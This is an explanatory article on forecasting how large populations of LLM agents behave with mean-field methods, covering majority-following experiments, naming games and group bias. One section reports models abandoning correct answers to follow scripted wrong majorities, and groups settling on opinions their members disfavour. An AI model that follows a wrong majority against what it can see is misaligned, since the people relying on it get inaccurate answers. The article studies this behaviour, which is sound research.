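# Predicting how thousands of copies of one AI agent behave together

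## How a mean-field forecast works and what it assumes

A mean-field forecast predicts how a large population will behave by treating each member as if it responds to the average of the individuals around it, rather than to each of them separately. Physicists devised the method for magnets, and it is now also used for epidemics, queueing networks and crowds. A newer use is for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to choose actions such as buying, posting or trading on a person's behalf. An LLM is a system trained on text to produce more text. Operators can start thousands of agents from one model, and the group can behave very differently from a single agent. For example, a slight tendency to follow the majority can lead a thousand agents to all make the same choice, even though it is harmless in a single agent.

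The method suits such agents because its main input, how an individual responds to a crowd, is easy to measure in them. Social scientists can rarely measure this directly in people. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that researchers can measure it in LLM agents by describing the crowd in a prompt and repeating the question as often as they like. An agent that receives the same prompt also behaves the same in a measurement as in a population, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory.

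### Copies, responses and actions

A copy is one running instance of an agent on a given model. Copies share the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but they can differ in prompt, memory, the information they receive and random sampling. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so two copies with the same prompt may answer differently.

An agent's response function is the probability that it takes an action, given what it sees of the other agents and the situation. If agents choose between A and B, and only the share x of agents choosing A varies, the response function is a curve, g(x). A population is homogeneous when every agent has the same response function.

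Having the same response function, choosing independently and taking the same action are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose g is 0.5 whatever the others do. A thousand copies that draw independently will split roughly 500 to 500, so they share a function but act differently. If g is 0.999, about 999 copies will choose A, and an observer might suspect coordination even though each copy still draws independently. If g is 0.5 but all the copies have the same prompt and the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, then all thousand choose A or all thousand choose B. Testing a single copy can't distinguish this population from the one that splits 500 to 500, because in both cases the copy chooses A half of the time.

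### The recipe

The forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure g. Tell one copy that a share x of the others has chosen A, ask it many times what it chooses, and record the fraction of A answers. Repeat for values of x between 0 and 1. Baumann and Starnini put each of their questions to an open-weight model 200 times, which leaves a standard error of at most 0.035 on each point of the curve.
2. Iterate. If the share is x now, the forecast for the next round is g(x), for the round after that g(g(x)), and so on.
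3. Find the fixed points, the shares that reproduce themselves when all agents respond to them. They solve x = g(x), and on a graph they lie where the curve crosses the diagonal.
4. Test each fixed point by the slope of g. A small gap d between the share and the fixed point becomes roughly the slope times d one round later. With a slope between −1 and 1 the gap dies out and the fixed point is stable. With a slope above 1 the gap grows, and with a slope below −1 the share jumps from side to side by ever larger amounts.

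A limit theorem, which Gast, Latella and Massink (2018) restate and sharpen in *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models*, justifies step 2. The theorem covers N identical objects, each of which moves at random between a finite number of states, with probabilities that may depend on the current share of objects in each state. If the objects move independently given those shares, then as N grows, the actual shares at any fixed time converge to those the iteration gives. An object's next move may also depend on its own present state, so the theorem also covers agents with a short memory, but the forecast then needs a larger table of probabilities instead of the single curve g.

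In a population of 1,000 copies with g(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, each copy leans toward the majority but chooses A one time in ten even when no other copy has. The equation x = 0.1 + 0.8x has one solution, x = 0.5, and the slope there is 0.8, so the even split is stable and the forecast approaches it from any starting point. If 900 copies start on A, the forecast for the next three rounds is 820, 756 and 705, and after ten rounds it is 543. If 100 start on A, the forecast rises toward 500 at the same pace.

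Random draws can decide the outcome when g(x) = 3x² − 2x³, the curve for copies that each look at three others picked at random and go with their majority. The curve has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Its slope, 6x − 6x², is zero at both ends and 1.5 in the middle, so the even split is unstable. If exactly 500 of 1,000 copies start on A, the forecast stays at 500. In an actual population, the random draws of the first round will leave, say, 516 copies on A. The surplus of 16 then grows by about half each round at first, taking the number on A to 524, 536 and 554. Ten rounds after the first, 989 copies are on A. If the first round had left 484 copies on A, the number would have fallen toward zero instead. The forecast of 500 is therefore correct as an average over many runs but wrong for every individual run.

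The even split is a tipping point here, a value at which a small change sends the population to a different outcome. Gast and colleagues warn that mean-field approximations are likely to be inaccurate in small systems with more than one stable outcome, and the cubic curve shows why. With ten copies, six on A, the next round leaves A in the minority about one time in ten. With 1,000 copies, 600 on A, the forecast for the next round is 648 and a reversal is practically impossible. The forecast is therefore reliable when there are enough copies, except close to the tipping point.

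The idea of letting an average determine itself goes back to theories of magnetism. Each atom in a piece of iron feels the pull of its neighbours, whose directions fluctuate. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) recounts that Pierre Weiss proposed a "molecular field" in 1907, and Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) describes the step as replacing the neighbours' fluctuating values with their averages. The result, now called the Curie–Weiss model, is an equation for one atom with the average on both sides. With no outside field and below a critical temperature, it has three solutions, two stable and magnetised in opposite directions, and an unstable unmagnetised one between them, as in the cubic example. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) applied similar reasoning to crowds. Each person has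 a threshold, the share of the group that must join a riot before that person does. If F(x) is the proportion of people with thresholds at or below x, the share rioting follows r(t+1) = F[r(t)] and comes to rest where F(r) = r. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, the person with threshold 0% breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1%, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2% replaces the person with threshold 1%, the riot ends with one rioter.

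The forecast uses F for a diverse crowd in the same way it uses g for identical copies, but the two cases differ in where chance enters. Granovetter's people always act once their threshold is met, so chance affects only who is in the crowd. A copy usually responds with some probability and draws afresh each time. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) tested the effect of this change in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* by replacing the hard threshold with a smooth response that errs about 3 percent of the time. They used crowds of 100 with thresholds averaging 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which Granovetter had found that the outcome jumps from about six rioters to nearly everyone. With hard thresholds, a quarter of the crowds mobilised almost completely and the rest failed. With smooth responses, participation climbed to 100 percent and the differences between crowds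 nearly vanished within 25 steps, or within ten steps in crowds of 1,000. Crowds of ten stayed hard to predict either way. Where too few people were willing to start, smooth responses made outcomes less predictable, because individual randomness sometimes set off a riot that hard thresholds would have ruled out. These results are mostly good news for forecasting large populations of copies, provided the copies' draws are independent.

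### How far one run strays from the forecast

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the choice of a copy that picks A with probability p has variance σ² = p(1 − p). When copies choose independently given x, their variances add, so the number choosing A has variance Nσ². The share choosing A is that number divided by N, so its variance is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N. The share's standard deviation, σ/√N, is the typical distance between one run and the forecast. At p = 0.5, it is 0.158 for ten copies and 0.016 for 1,000. A departure from the forecast that arises only because the population is finite is called a finite-size effect.

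Deviations accumulate over many rounds, by an amount that depends on the slope of g. In the linear example, each round keeps 0.8 of the previous deviation and adds a new one. The steady-state formula that Gast and colleagues derive then reduces to a variance of σ²/N divided by 1 − 0.8², which gives a standard deviation of 0.026, or about 26 copies either side of 500. With a slope of 0.98, the standard deviation would be 0.079. A population with a single stable outcome can therefore still move well away from it if the slope there is close to 1. The forecast is more accurate for the average over repeated runs than for any one run. Gast and colleagues prove that when there is one stable outcome of the usual kind, the error in forecasting that average shrinks as 1/N. In their two examples of that kind, a correction for this error brings it below 1 percent with ten objects.

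All of this changes if the deviations are correlated. Let ρ be the pairwise correlation, which measures how strongly two agents' deviations from their expected actions move together, and suppose it is the same for every pair. The variance of the sum now contains N variances of σ² and also N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/N + ρσ²(1 − 1/N)

As the population grows, the term σ²/N shrinks toward zero and the other term rises toward ρσ². This limit is the correlation floor, the variance that remains no matter how many agents are added. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same floor for populations of LLM agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives it as p(1 − p)ρ for yes-or-no choices.

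A convenient way to express the damage is the effective number: how many independent agents would produce an average as variable as that of the actual, correlated population. Setting σ² divided by the effective number equal to the variance above and solving gives

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The correction comes from Leslie Kish's work of 1965 on clustered samples, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of LLM agents. For 1,000 copies and ρ = 0.05 the effective number is 19.6. The table gives the standard deviation of the share when each copy chooses A with probability 0.5.

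| Copies | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.113 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.112 | 20.0 |

In a group of ten, the correlation has little effect. With 1,000 copies, the share strays seven times as far from its expected value as it would if the copies were independent, and increasing the group to 10,000 barely makes the share more predictable. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.001, which a test on a few pairs of copies would never detect, reduces the effective number of copies from 1,000 to 500.

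Published values of ρ do not all measure the same quantity. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimates ρ from how often two agents give the same answer. By that measure, copies that each choose A with probability 0.999 score close to 1, even if they choose independently and so have zero correlation in the sense used above.

### Interchangeable copies need not be independent

Copies of an agent can make correlated choices even if they have the same response function and never communicate. Copies with the same weights, prompt and information are exchangeable almost by construction, meaning that any pattern of choices is exactly as likely after the agents swap names as before, but exchangeability does not guarantee independence.

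A simple counterexample is the model that *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses for the errors of agents that share a base model. With probability ρ, all agents follow one common draw; otherwise each draws independently. Suppose ρ = 0.05 and each draw gives A with probability p = 0.5. In nineteen rounds out of twenty, on average, about half of 1,000 copies choose A, and in the remaining round all of them choose A or all choose B. The copies are interchangeable and each chooses A half of the time, but the correlation between any two is 0.05.

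A very different population can have the same ρ. Suppose something all the copies share, such as the wording of a news item, sets everyone's probability of A to 0.61 in half of the rounds and 0.39 in the others, and the copies then choose independently. The correlation is again about 0.05 and the effective number again about 20, but this population never comes close to unanimity. So ρ determines how much the average varies but gives little information about the worst round, which is often what an operator most wants to know.

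In both populations, chance first sets a hidden variable, and the choices are independent once that variable is given. A classical theorem guarantees this structure for any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no choices. Whether copies count as independent therefore depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. With the question and the experimental run held fixed, the correlation between the errors of two copies of one model was close to zero, from −0.010 to +0.032 depending on the model. Across questions it was 0.906, because all copies of a model tend to miss a given question in the same direction and by a similar amount. Thirty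 copies then have an effective number of about 1.1, and averaging thirty answers cut the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 percent.

The prompt was another hidden variable in that experiment. Some models had received different versions of the instructions in different runs, and when the researchers compared errors without accounting for the run, the correlation between teammates reached 0.65 in one model. A companion paper, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), gives the general rule for answers that are either right or wrong. The correlation, ρ, equals the variance of the success probability across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average success probability. This ρ measures how much the questions differ, so it can be positive even if the copies never interact.

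A response function measured in the same situation the copies will face can therefore be accurate to within σ/√N, while one averaged over many situations may be right on average but badly off on each occasion. Testing one copy at a time and pooling the results across situations cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to run many copies under shared conditions on several occasions, then compare the spread of the copies' average across occasions with σ/√N.

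### The three assumptions

A forecast based on a single copy's response curve assumes that every agent has that same curve, that the agents choose independently of one another given the shared state, and that they are all exposed to the same average.

Of these assumptions, a single response function is the easiest to drop. If a fraction w of the population responds by g₁ and the rest by g₂, and everyone sees the same x, the next share is w·g₁(x) + (1 − w)·g₂(x), and the forecast uses that mixture instead. Gast and colleagues note that their theorem covers several classes of objects in the same way. Diversity can even reduce variance. If half the agents always choose A and half always choose B, the share is 0.5 with no variance. Errors arise when a forecaster tests one type and applies its response function to everyone. This can happen even with copies of one model, because a copy's response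 may also depend on its memory, its assigned persona or the content in front of it. Baumann and Starnini describe each variable left out of the measurement as a potential source of error. Mean-field games, in which every agent also optimises against the average, make a similar assumption. *Neural Mean-Field Games* (Thöni, Bachrach and Kachman, 2025) describes its players as statistically identical.

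Agents that react to one another can still be nearly independent if they react only to the average of a large population. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) explains that when each member of a system influences the others only weakly, the dependence among any fixed group of members vanishes as the population grows. Mathematicians call this result propagation of chaos. It doesn't rule out dependence caused by a common shock, an event such as a false report or a model update that changes many agents' behaviour at once. With such shocks, the population's path stays random however large the population gets.

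A mean-field forecast assumes that every agent responds to the same average, an assumption Granovetter already doubted. The simple threshold model supposes what he called "complete connectedness", in which each person responds to everybody else, wherever they are. The 1965 Watts riot, by contrast, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days and a wide area. The mathematics is also most secure in the fully connected case. According to *Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2021), populations stay close to their mean-field path over finite periods if all agents act on the distribution of actions in the full population, but for incomplete networks it had been unclear whether a suitable approximation exists in general. Granovetter gives an example in which the average leads to the wrong prediction. A man will join a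 riot once half the crowd has, and 48 people out of 100 are rioting, so the average predicts that he will stay out. But he knows 20 of the people there, 15 of those friends are already rioting, and he gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. With that weighting, 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5 percent, so he joins too.

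## A group in which every agent sees what all the others chose

A mean-field forecast is best justified when every agent sees what all the others chose. *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied such groups, built from ten models of the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It found that one number per model largely predicts whether a group will agree. The ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models follow the same kind of curve, but the best-known result, a maximum size for groups that can agree, looks more like a weakness of the older models.

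### The experiment

Half the agents start with the letter k and half with the letter z, two options that have no meaning. At every step, the software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one currently supports. It then prompts the agent to choose which letter to support, and the answer becomes that agent's new choice. The prompt contains no instruction to agree. Agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the agent's own current choice. One unit of time is N steps, so each agent gets one turn per unit on average.

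The researchers used letters instead of words because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". Some bias remained between k and z, so the software also swapped the two letters at random between steps to cancel it.

Groups of 50 agents had ten units of time to agree. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, Llama 3 70B in some, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in none.

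### The response curve and the magnet

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group by its average opinion, m, which is the number of agents on the first option minus the number on the second, divided by N. It equals 1 or −1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the group is evenly split. In terms of the share x on the first option, m = 2x − 1. The probability that an agent picks the first option closely followed

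P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent tosses a coin whatever the others do, and at very large β it practically always joins the majority. If 60 percent of the group supports the first option, so that m = 0.2, an agent with β = 1.5 picks it 65 percent of the time and an agent with β = 4 picks it 83 percent of the time.

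The curve fitted nine of the ten models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no measurable majority force and even leaned slightly against small majorities.

An atom in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet obeys the same formula. In that model, m is the magnetisation and β is the inverse of the temperature, so a hot magnet corresponds to agents that choose almost at random. The match is useful because physicists worked out long ago how a large population with this response behaves. It is only a match in the shape of the response, so it doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

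An agent that picks the first option with probability P contributes P − (1 − P) to the average opinion, which works out as tanh(βm). The group therefore comes to rest where

m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split, m* = 0, always solves this equation. The slope of the right-hand side at that point is β, so the even split is stable when β is below 1 and unstable when β is above 1. Iterating the equation from m = 0.5 with β = 0.8 gives 0.38, 0.30 and 0.23, and the values keep shrinking towards zero. With β = 1.5, the same starting value gives 0.64, 0.74 and 0.80 and settles at 0.86, which means that 93 percent of the agents support one option and 7 percent the other. Because only one agent moves at a time, a real group drifts towards the same resting points gradually, at an average rate of tanh(βm) − m.

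Independence is the only one of the forecast's three assumptions that is in much doubt here. Varying the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.2 to 1.0 did not substantially change the curve. Much of the randomness in P(m) therefore probably comes from details that vary between prompts, such as the random names and swapped letters, so copies that all received the same list might make the same mistakes.

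### From partial to complete agreement

A majority force above 1 is enough to break an even split but not to bring everyone into line. Once all N agents agree, an agent that gets its turn still leaves the majority with probability 1 − P(1), which is about e^(−2β). On average, then, about N·e^(−2β) agents dissent at any moment. That number drops below one when β exceeds

β_t ≈ (ln N)/2

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold differently. They calculate how far m typically fluctuates around m* and determine when that is far enough for m to reach 1. For 50 agents, β_t is about 2.0, and for 1,000 it is about 3.5.

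A group stays close to an even split when β is below 1, forms a lasting majority with a few dissenters, who change over time, when β is between 1 and β_t, and agrees completely when β is above β_t. The table shows the outcome for some values of β. Its last column gives e^(2β), which is the formula solved for N and is only a rough guide when β is small.

| Majority force β | Resting opinion m* | Share in the majority | Largest group likely to agree completely |
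|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% | agreement only by chance |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | about 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 97% | about 45 |
| 3.75 | 0.999 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

The way the time to reach agreement grows with group size also changes at β_t. If every agent always joined the majority, the group would agree once every agent in the minority had had a turn. With random turns, that takes roughly ln N units of time, about 4 for 50 agents and 7 for 1,000. Below β_t, all the remaining dissenters have to switch before anyone else leaves the majority, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the group grows. At β = 0, each choice is a coin toss, and the chance that 50 tosses all match is about one in 560 trillion, so agreement is possible but the expected wait is extremely long.

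### Critical group sizes

De Marzo and colleagues found that β fell as groups grew, so a forecaster can't measure it once for a model and use that value for every group size. In the weaker models, β was close to 1 with only a few tens of agents, while in the strongest it was still well above 1 with a thousand. Since β_t rises with N, the two curves must cross, and they do so at the critical group size. Above that size, a group is very unlikely to agree completely in any reasonable time.

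The estimated limits are about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest group in the study, so its limit is unknown. An earlier calculation, which used β = 1 as the criterion, gave limits of about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o, which the researchers already described as upper bounds. The estimate of 30 for Llama fits the group runs better, because its groups of 50 agreed only some of the time. The figures for the largest groups are less certain, because De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo in only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

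The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as "AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale". The new title specifies the mechanism, majority following, which makes the claim narrower than "coordinate" alone might suggest. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, describes a group above its critical size as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. That is misleading, because an agent that has no memory and cannot see its own last choice cannot stick to it. In an oversized group, agents keep changing sides while the totals stay roughly level or lopsided.

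### Does capability set the limit?

De Marzo and colleagues connect a model's critical size to its general ability. Across the ten models, β at N = 50 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. Its correlation with the length of text a model can take in was only 0.49, and they conclude that understanding matters more than text length. Ten models are not really enough to support that comparison. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from roughly 0.25 to 0.94 for the first correlation and from −0.20 to 0.86 for the second, so they overlap heavily. Several of the models are also closely related, so there are fewer than ten independent observations.

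The evidence that critical size grows exponentially with capability is even weaker. The researchers didn't measure how β changes with group size in Claude 3 Opus, because of the cost, and left GPT-4 off the plot because it overlapped with GPT-4 Turbo. They also excluded GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the fitted line because they had only lower bounds for those two. That left at most six models, and an exponential is easy to fit to six points. The two excluded models lay far above the line. A later version of the analysis found a similar trend on six different benchmarks, but strong models tend to do well on all of them, so the six results are far from independent.

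"Beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of about 150 on the stable relationships one person can maintain. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021) explains that the figure was extrapolated to humans from a regression of group size on brain structure in primates, and that several studies found no significant relationship between the two. Surveys of actual personal networks do give similar numbers. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* puts the average at about 154, using sources that include Christmas card lists and phone records. The comparison with the agents is only an analogy, because human relationships take time and memory to maintain, while the agents get a complete list of everyone's choices and only need to see which letter is more common. Nobody has shown that 1,000 people given the same list and question would fail to agree, so the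 experiment gives little reason to call the agents' coordination superhuman.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the limit arises because the older models miscount long lists, and concluded that the social wording of the original prompt was responsible instead. They gave the models plain sequences of k and z and asked for the more frequent letter. On nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 percent, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown no majority force with the original prompt.

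*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after refitting β for six models with the original prompt. In GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, β fell with group size, as before. It did not fall in the reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which counted the lists perfectly, or in DeepSeek, where it stayed at about 1.9. The paper attributes the decline to the step in which a model counts the list.

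This is the more convincing account of why β declines. The control that De Marzo and colleagues used changed the format as well as the question, and a string of letters is easier to count than hundreds of names with a letter beside each. In an earlier control, they kept the list of friends and asked GPT-4 Turbo directly for the majority's opinion. The curve became much steeper, but it still flattened as the list grew. Wording therefore seems to affect how strongly a model follows the majority it identifies, and list length affects how well it identifies that majority.

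Whether newer groups have a size limit depends on the criterion. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* uses β = 1, which makes DeepSeek's critical size infinite. Complete agreement is a stricter standard, and a constant β of 1.9 meets it only in groups of up to about 45 agents. A thousand DeepSeek agents would form a stable majority of around 973, with about 27 dissenters at any time, too few to matter much to an operator worried about herding.

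### When the majority is wrong

In an interview for Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo called the set-up deliberately minimal, with no memory, no stakes and no correct answer, and expected goals or rewards to make coordination easier. If there is a correct answer, researchers can also test whether agents follow a majority that is plainly wrong. The psychologist Solomon Asch tested this on people in the 1950s by having actors give the same wrong answer about which of several lines matched another in length, and many participants went along with them.

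Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested the same idea on 12 open models that can read images. The models compared lines, colours or numbers of dots, and the researchers kept only images that a model always judged correctly when alone. They then added scripted wrong answers from other participants. In most models the probability of a wrong answer rose steadily as the number of participants increased to ten, in some almost to certainty. In a few large models it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people. Models conformed more on harder images, and greater confidence in the right answer did not consistently make them conform less.

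The most useful result for forecasting is that disagreement within the group reduces conformity. Conformity dropped markedly when a fifth of the scripted answers were correct, and almost vanished when half were. On a question with a known answer, an agent therefore abandons its own view only when a heavy majority disagrees with it, not when the group is evenly divided. Models also conformed more to groups labeled "scientists" or "judges" than to groups labeled "kids" or "chatbots", so an agent may follow other agents less if it knows they are agents.

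Other experiments cast doubt on whether this kind of conformity is general. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority on a perceptual question. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform but the Llama models still did not, which suggests that some apparent conformity comes from a model reproducing a famous result. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it covered, but mainly when the group's answer was close to what the model would have said anyway. Ten peers seldom had much more influence than five, and often had less. We therefore can't assume that a majority force measured on meaningless letters also applies to questions on which the model has a view.

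### Groups held against their own preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add such a view to the formula. They used nine newer models, among them Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects from immigration to pizza and pasta. The response now followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where h is the model's bias. A positive h favours the first opinion, with the same effect as adding h to the average opinion the agent sees.

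Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent facing an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends with about 99 percent on it. But the equation m = tanh[β(m + h)] has two more solutions. One is a stable state in which only 6 percent support the first opinion, and the other is a tipping point at 28 percent. A large group that starts below the tipping point settles near 6 percent, even though its members favour the first opinion. These two solutions exist only if β is above 1 and the bias h is small enough. A stronger pull towards the majority raises the limit on the bias, from 0.27 at β = 2 to 0.43 at β = 3, so a group can stay on the less favoured opinion despite a stronger preference for the other.

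Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B behaved like this when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to "gender self-identification". When 70 percent of the agents started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended there, and when 90 percent did, nearly all runs ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias was so strong that the group chose renewable energy from every starting point. Agents that never change their opinion can also push a group into the trap, and the group can remain there after they leave.

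This study contains the clearest test of the forecast. For each model, the researchers took 20 random opinion pairs, started ten groups per pair with 95 percent of the agents on the disfavoured side, and checked which groups stayed there. The boundary calculated from β and h correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed from those whose groups returned to the favoured side. Curves measured one agent at a time therefore predicted how groups of 50 would behave, including how the outcome depended on the starting split. More than 60 percent of the pairs lay inside the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

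De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title for any group that settles on the opposite option from the one it would reach after starting evenly split, so a group that favours pasta and ends on pizza would count. They also estimate h from agents that can see a crowd's choices, rather than from agents tested alone.

The follow-up reverses the earlier finding on group size. For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups of these models may therefore be easier to trap, even though the models ran with reasoning switched off or at a minimum. Group size can have quite different effects when agents meet in pairs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that those effects are nonlinear.

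The response curve also depends on the prompt as well as the model. In the original study, tanh fit Llama 3 70B's curve poorly under two of five prompt wordings. In the newer models, the curve stayed S-shaped under all five wordings, but β and h shifted enough that an opinion pair could be inside the trap region under one wording and outside it under another.

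## Pairs of agents settling on a shared word

Agents that interact with one partner at a time know much less about their population than agents that see a list of everyone's choices. Mean-field methods can still forecast what a large population of such agents will do, but the forecaster has to measure how an agent responds to every possible history of meetings, rather than a single response curve.

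### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to settle on a shared word without any central authority. Software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words before seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. The goal in each agent's prompt is to maximise its own points, and the prompt lists both players' words and the points from the agent's last five meetings. It describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a population, so the history of an agent that has met five different partners reads as if they were all the same one.

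Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with four models, mostly in groups of 24 agents, querying the model at every meeting. They found that a group can acquire a bias that its members lack. Agents with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but groups of those agents settled on one letter more often than the other.

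In Llama 3.1 70B, the bias toward M appeared at the third meeting. An agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time with an empty memory and 48.7 percent after one meeting, neither clearly different from an even split. After two meetings, it chose M 56.3 percent of the time. The model responded differently to histories that were identical except for swapped letters. An agent that had said M when its partner said Q, and then Q when its partner said M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

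### Replacing the model with a table of probabilities

Querying a model at every meeting is impractical for populations of many thousands, so Flint et al. first measured each model's whole response function and then simulated the population without querying it again. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

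The record of one meeting can take four forms, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. There are therefore 4 possible memories of one meeting, 16 of two meetings, and so on up to 1,024 of five. Together with the empty memory, that makes 1,365. For each one, Flint et al. gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the scores it assigned to the possible next words. If w₁ and w₂ are the scores of the two allowed words, the probability of choosing the first word is

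q = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

where T is the temperature, which they set to 0.5. At that setting, a word whose score is higher by 1 has an 88 percent chance. During a simulation, the program looks up q for an agent's current memory and draws a random number. One table serves every agent, and according to Quadir, in a press release from City St George's, University of London, the simulations went up to a million agents.

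The shortcut depends on the prompt asking for the word before the reasons, so that the word always appears at a known place in the answer and no earlier reasoning can affect it. For agents that reason before they choose, a researcher would have to collect many complete answers for each memory.

Flint et al. checked the shortcut in two ways. For Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her", they compared the table with 1,000 written answers for each of the 64 memories of three meetings. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran whole groups with live queries, using Phi-4 for two word pairs and Llama for one, and the outcomes closely matched the simulations at each group size. This second check is less precise because it used only 50 live runs per size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama. With 20 runs, the standard error on the share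 of runs ending on a given word can be as high as 11 percentage points.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

With the tables in hand, Flint et al. ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for each model and word pair. Comparing an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group ended on revealed three kinds of mismatch, and both Llama and GPT-4o showed all of them:

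- Amplified bias: agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" on their first choice, and groups ended on "Mexican" even more often.
- Induced bias: agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- Reversed bias: agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his". Llama groups ended on the same word almost every time, whereas GPT-4o showed only mild group effects at this size.

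Flint et al. call all three patterns "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's outcome doesn't match its members' first preferences, whether or not either conflicts with human values. In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, where each agent has a fixed bias, only amplification occurs. Induction and reversal require agents whose preferences depend on their history.

### The rate equation

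To forecast a very large population, Flint et al. track the fraction of agents with each memory. If x_k is the fraction with memory k, it changes according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k counts the agents that leave memory k. Every meeting adds a new record to an agent's memory, so every agent with memory k leaves it at its next meeting. The double sum counts the agents that arrive at k. A randomly chosen agent has memory i and its partner memory j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then ends up with memory k. An agent whose memory is unchanged after the meeting counts in both terms, so it has no net effect.

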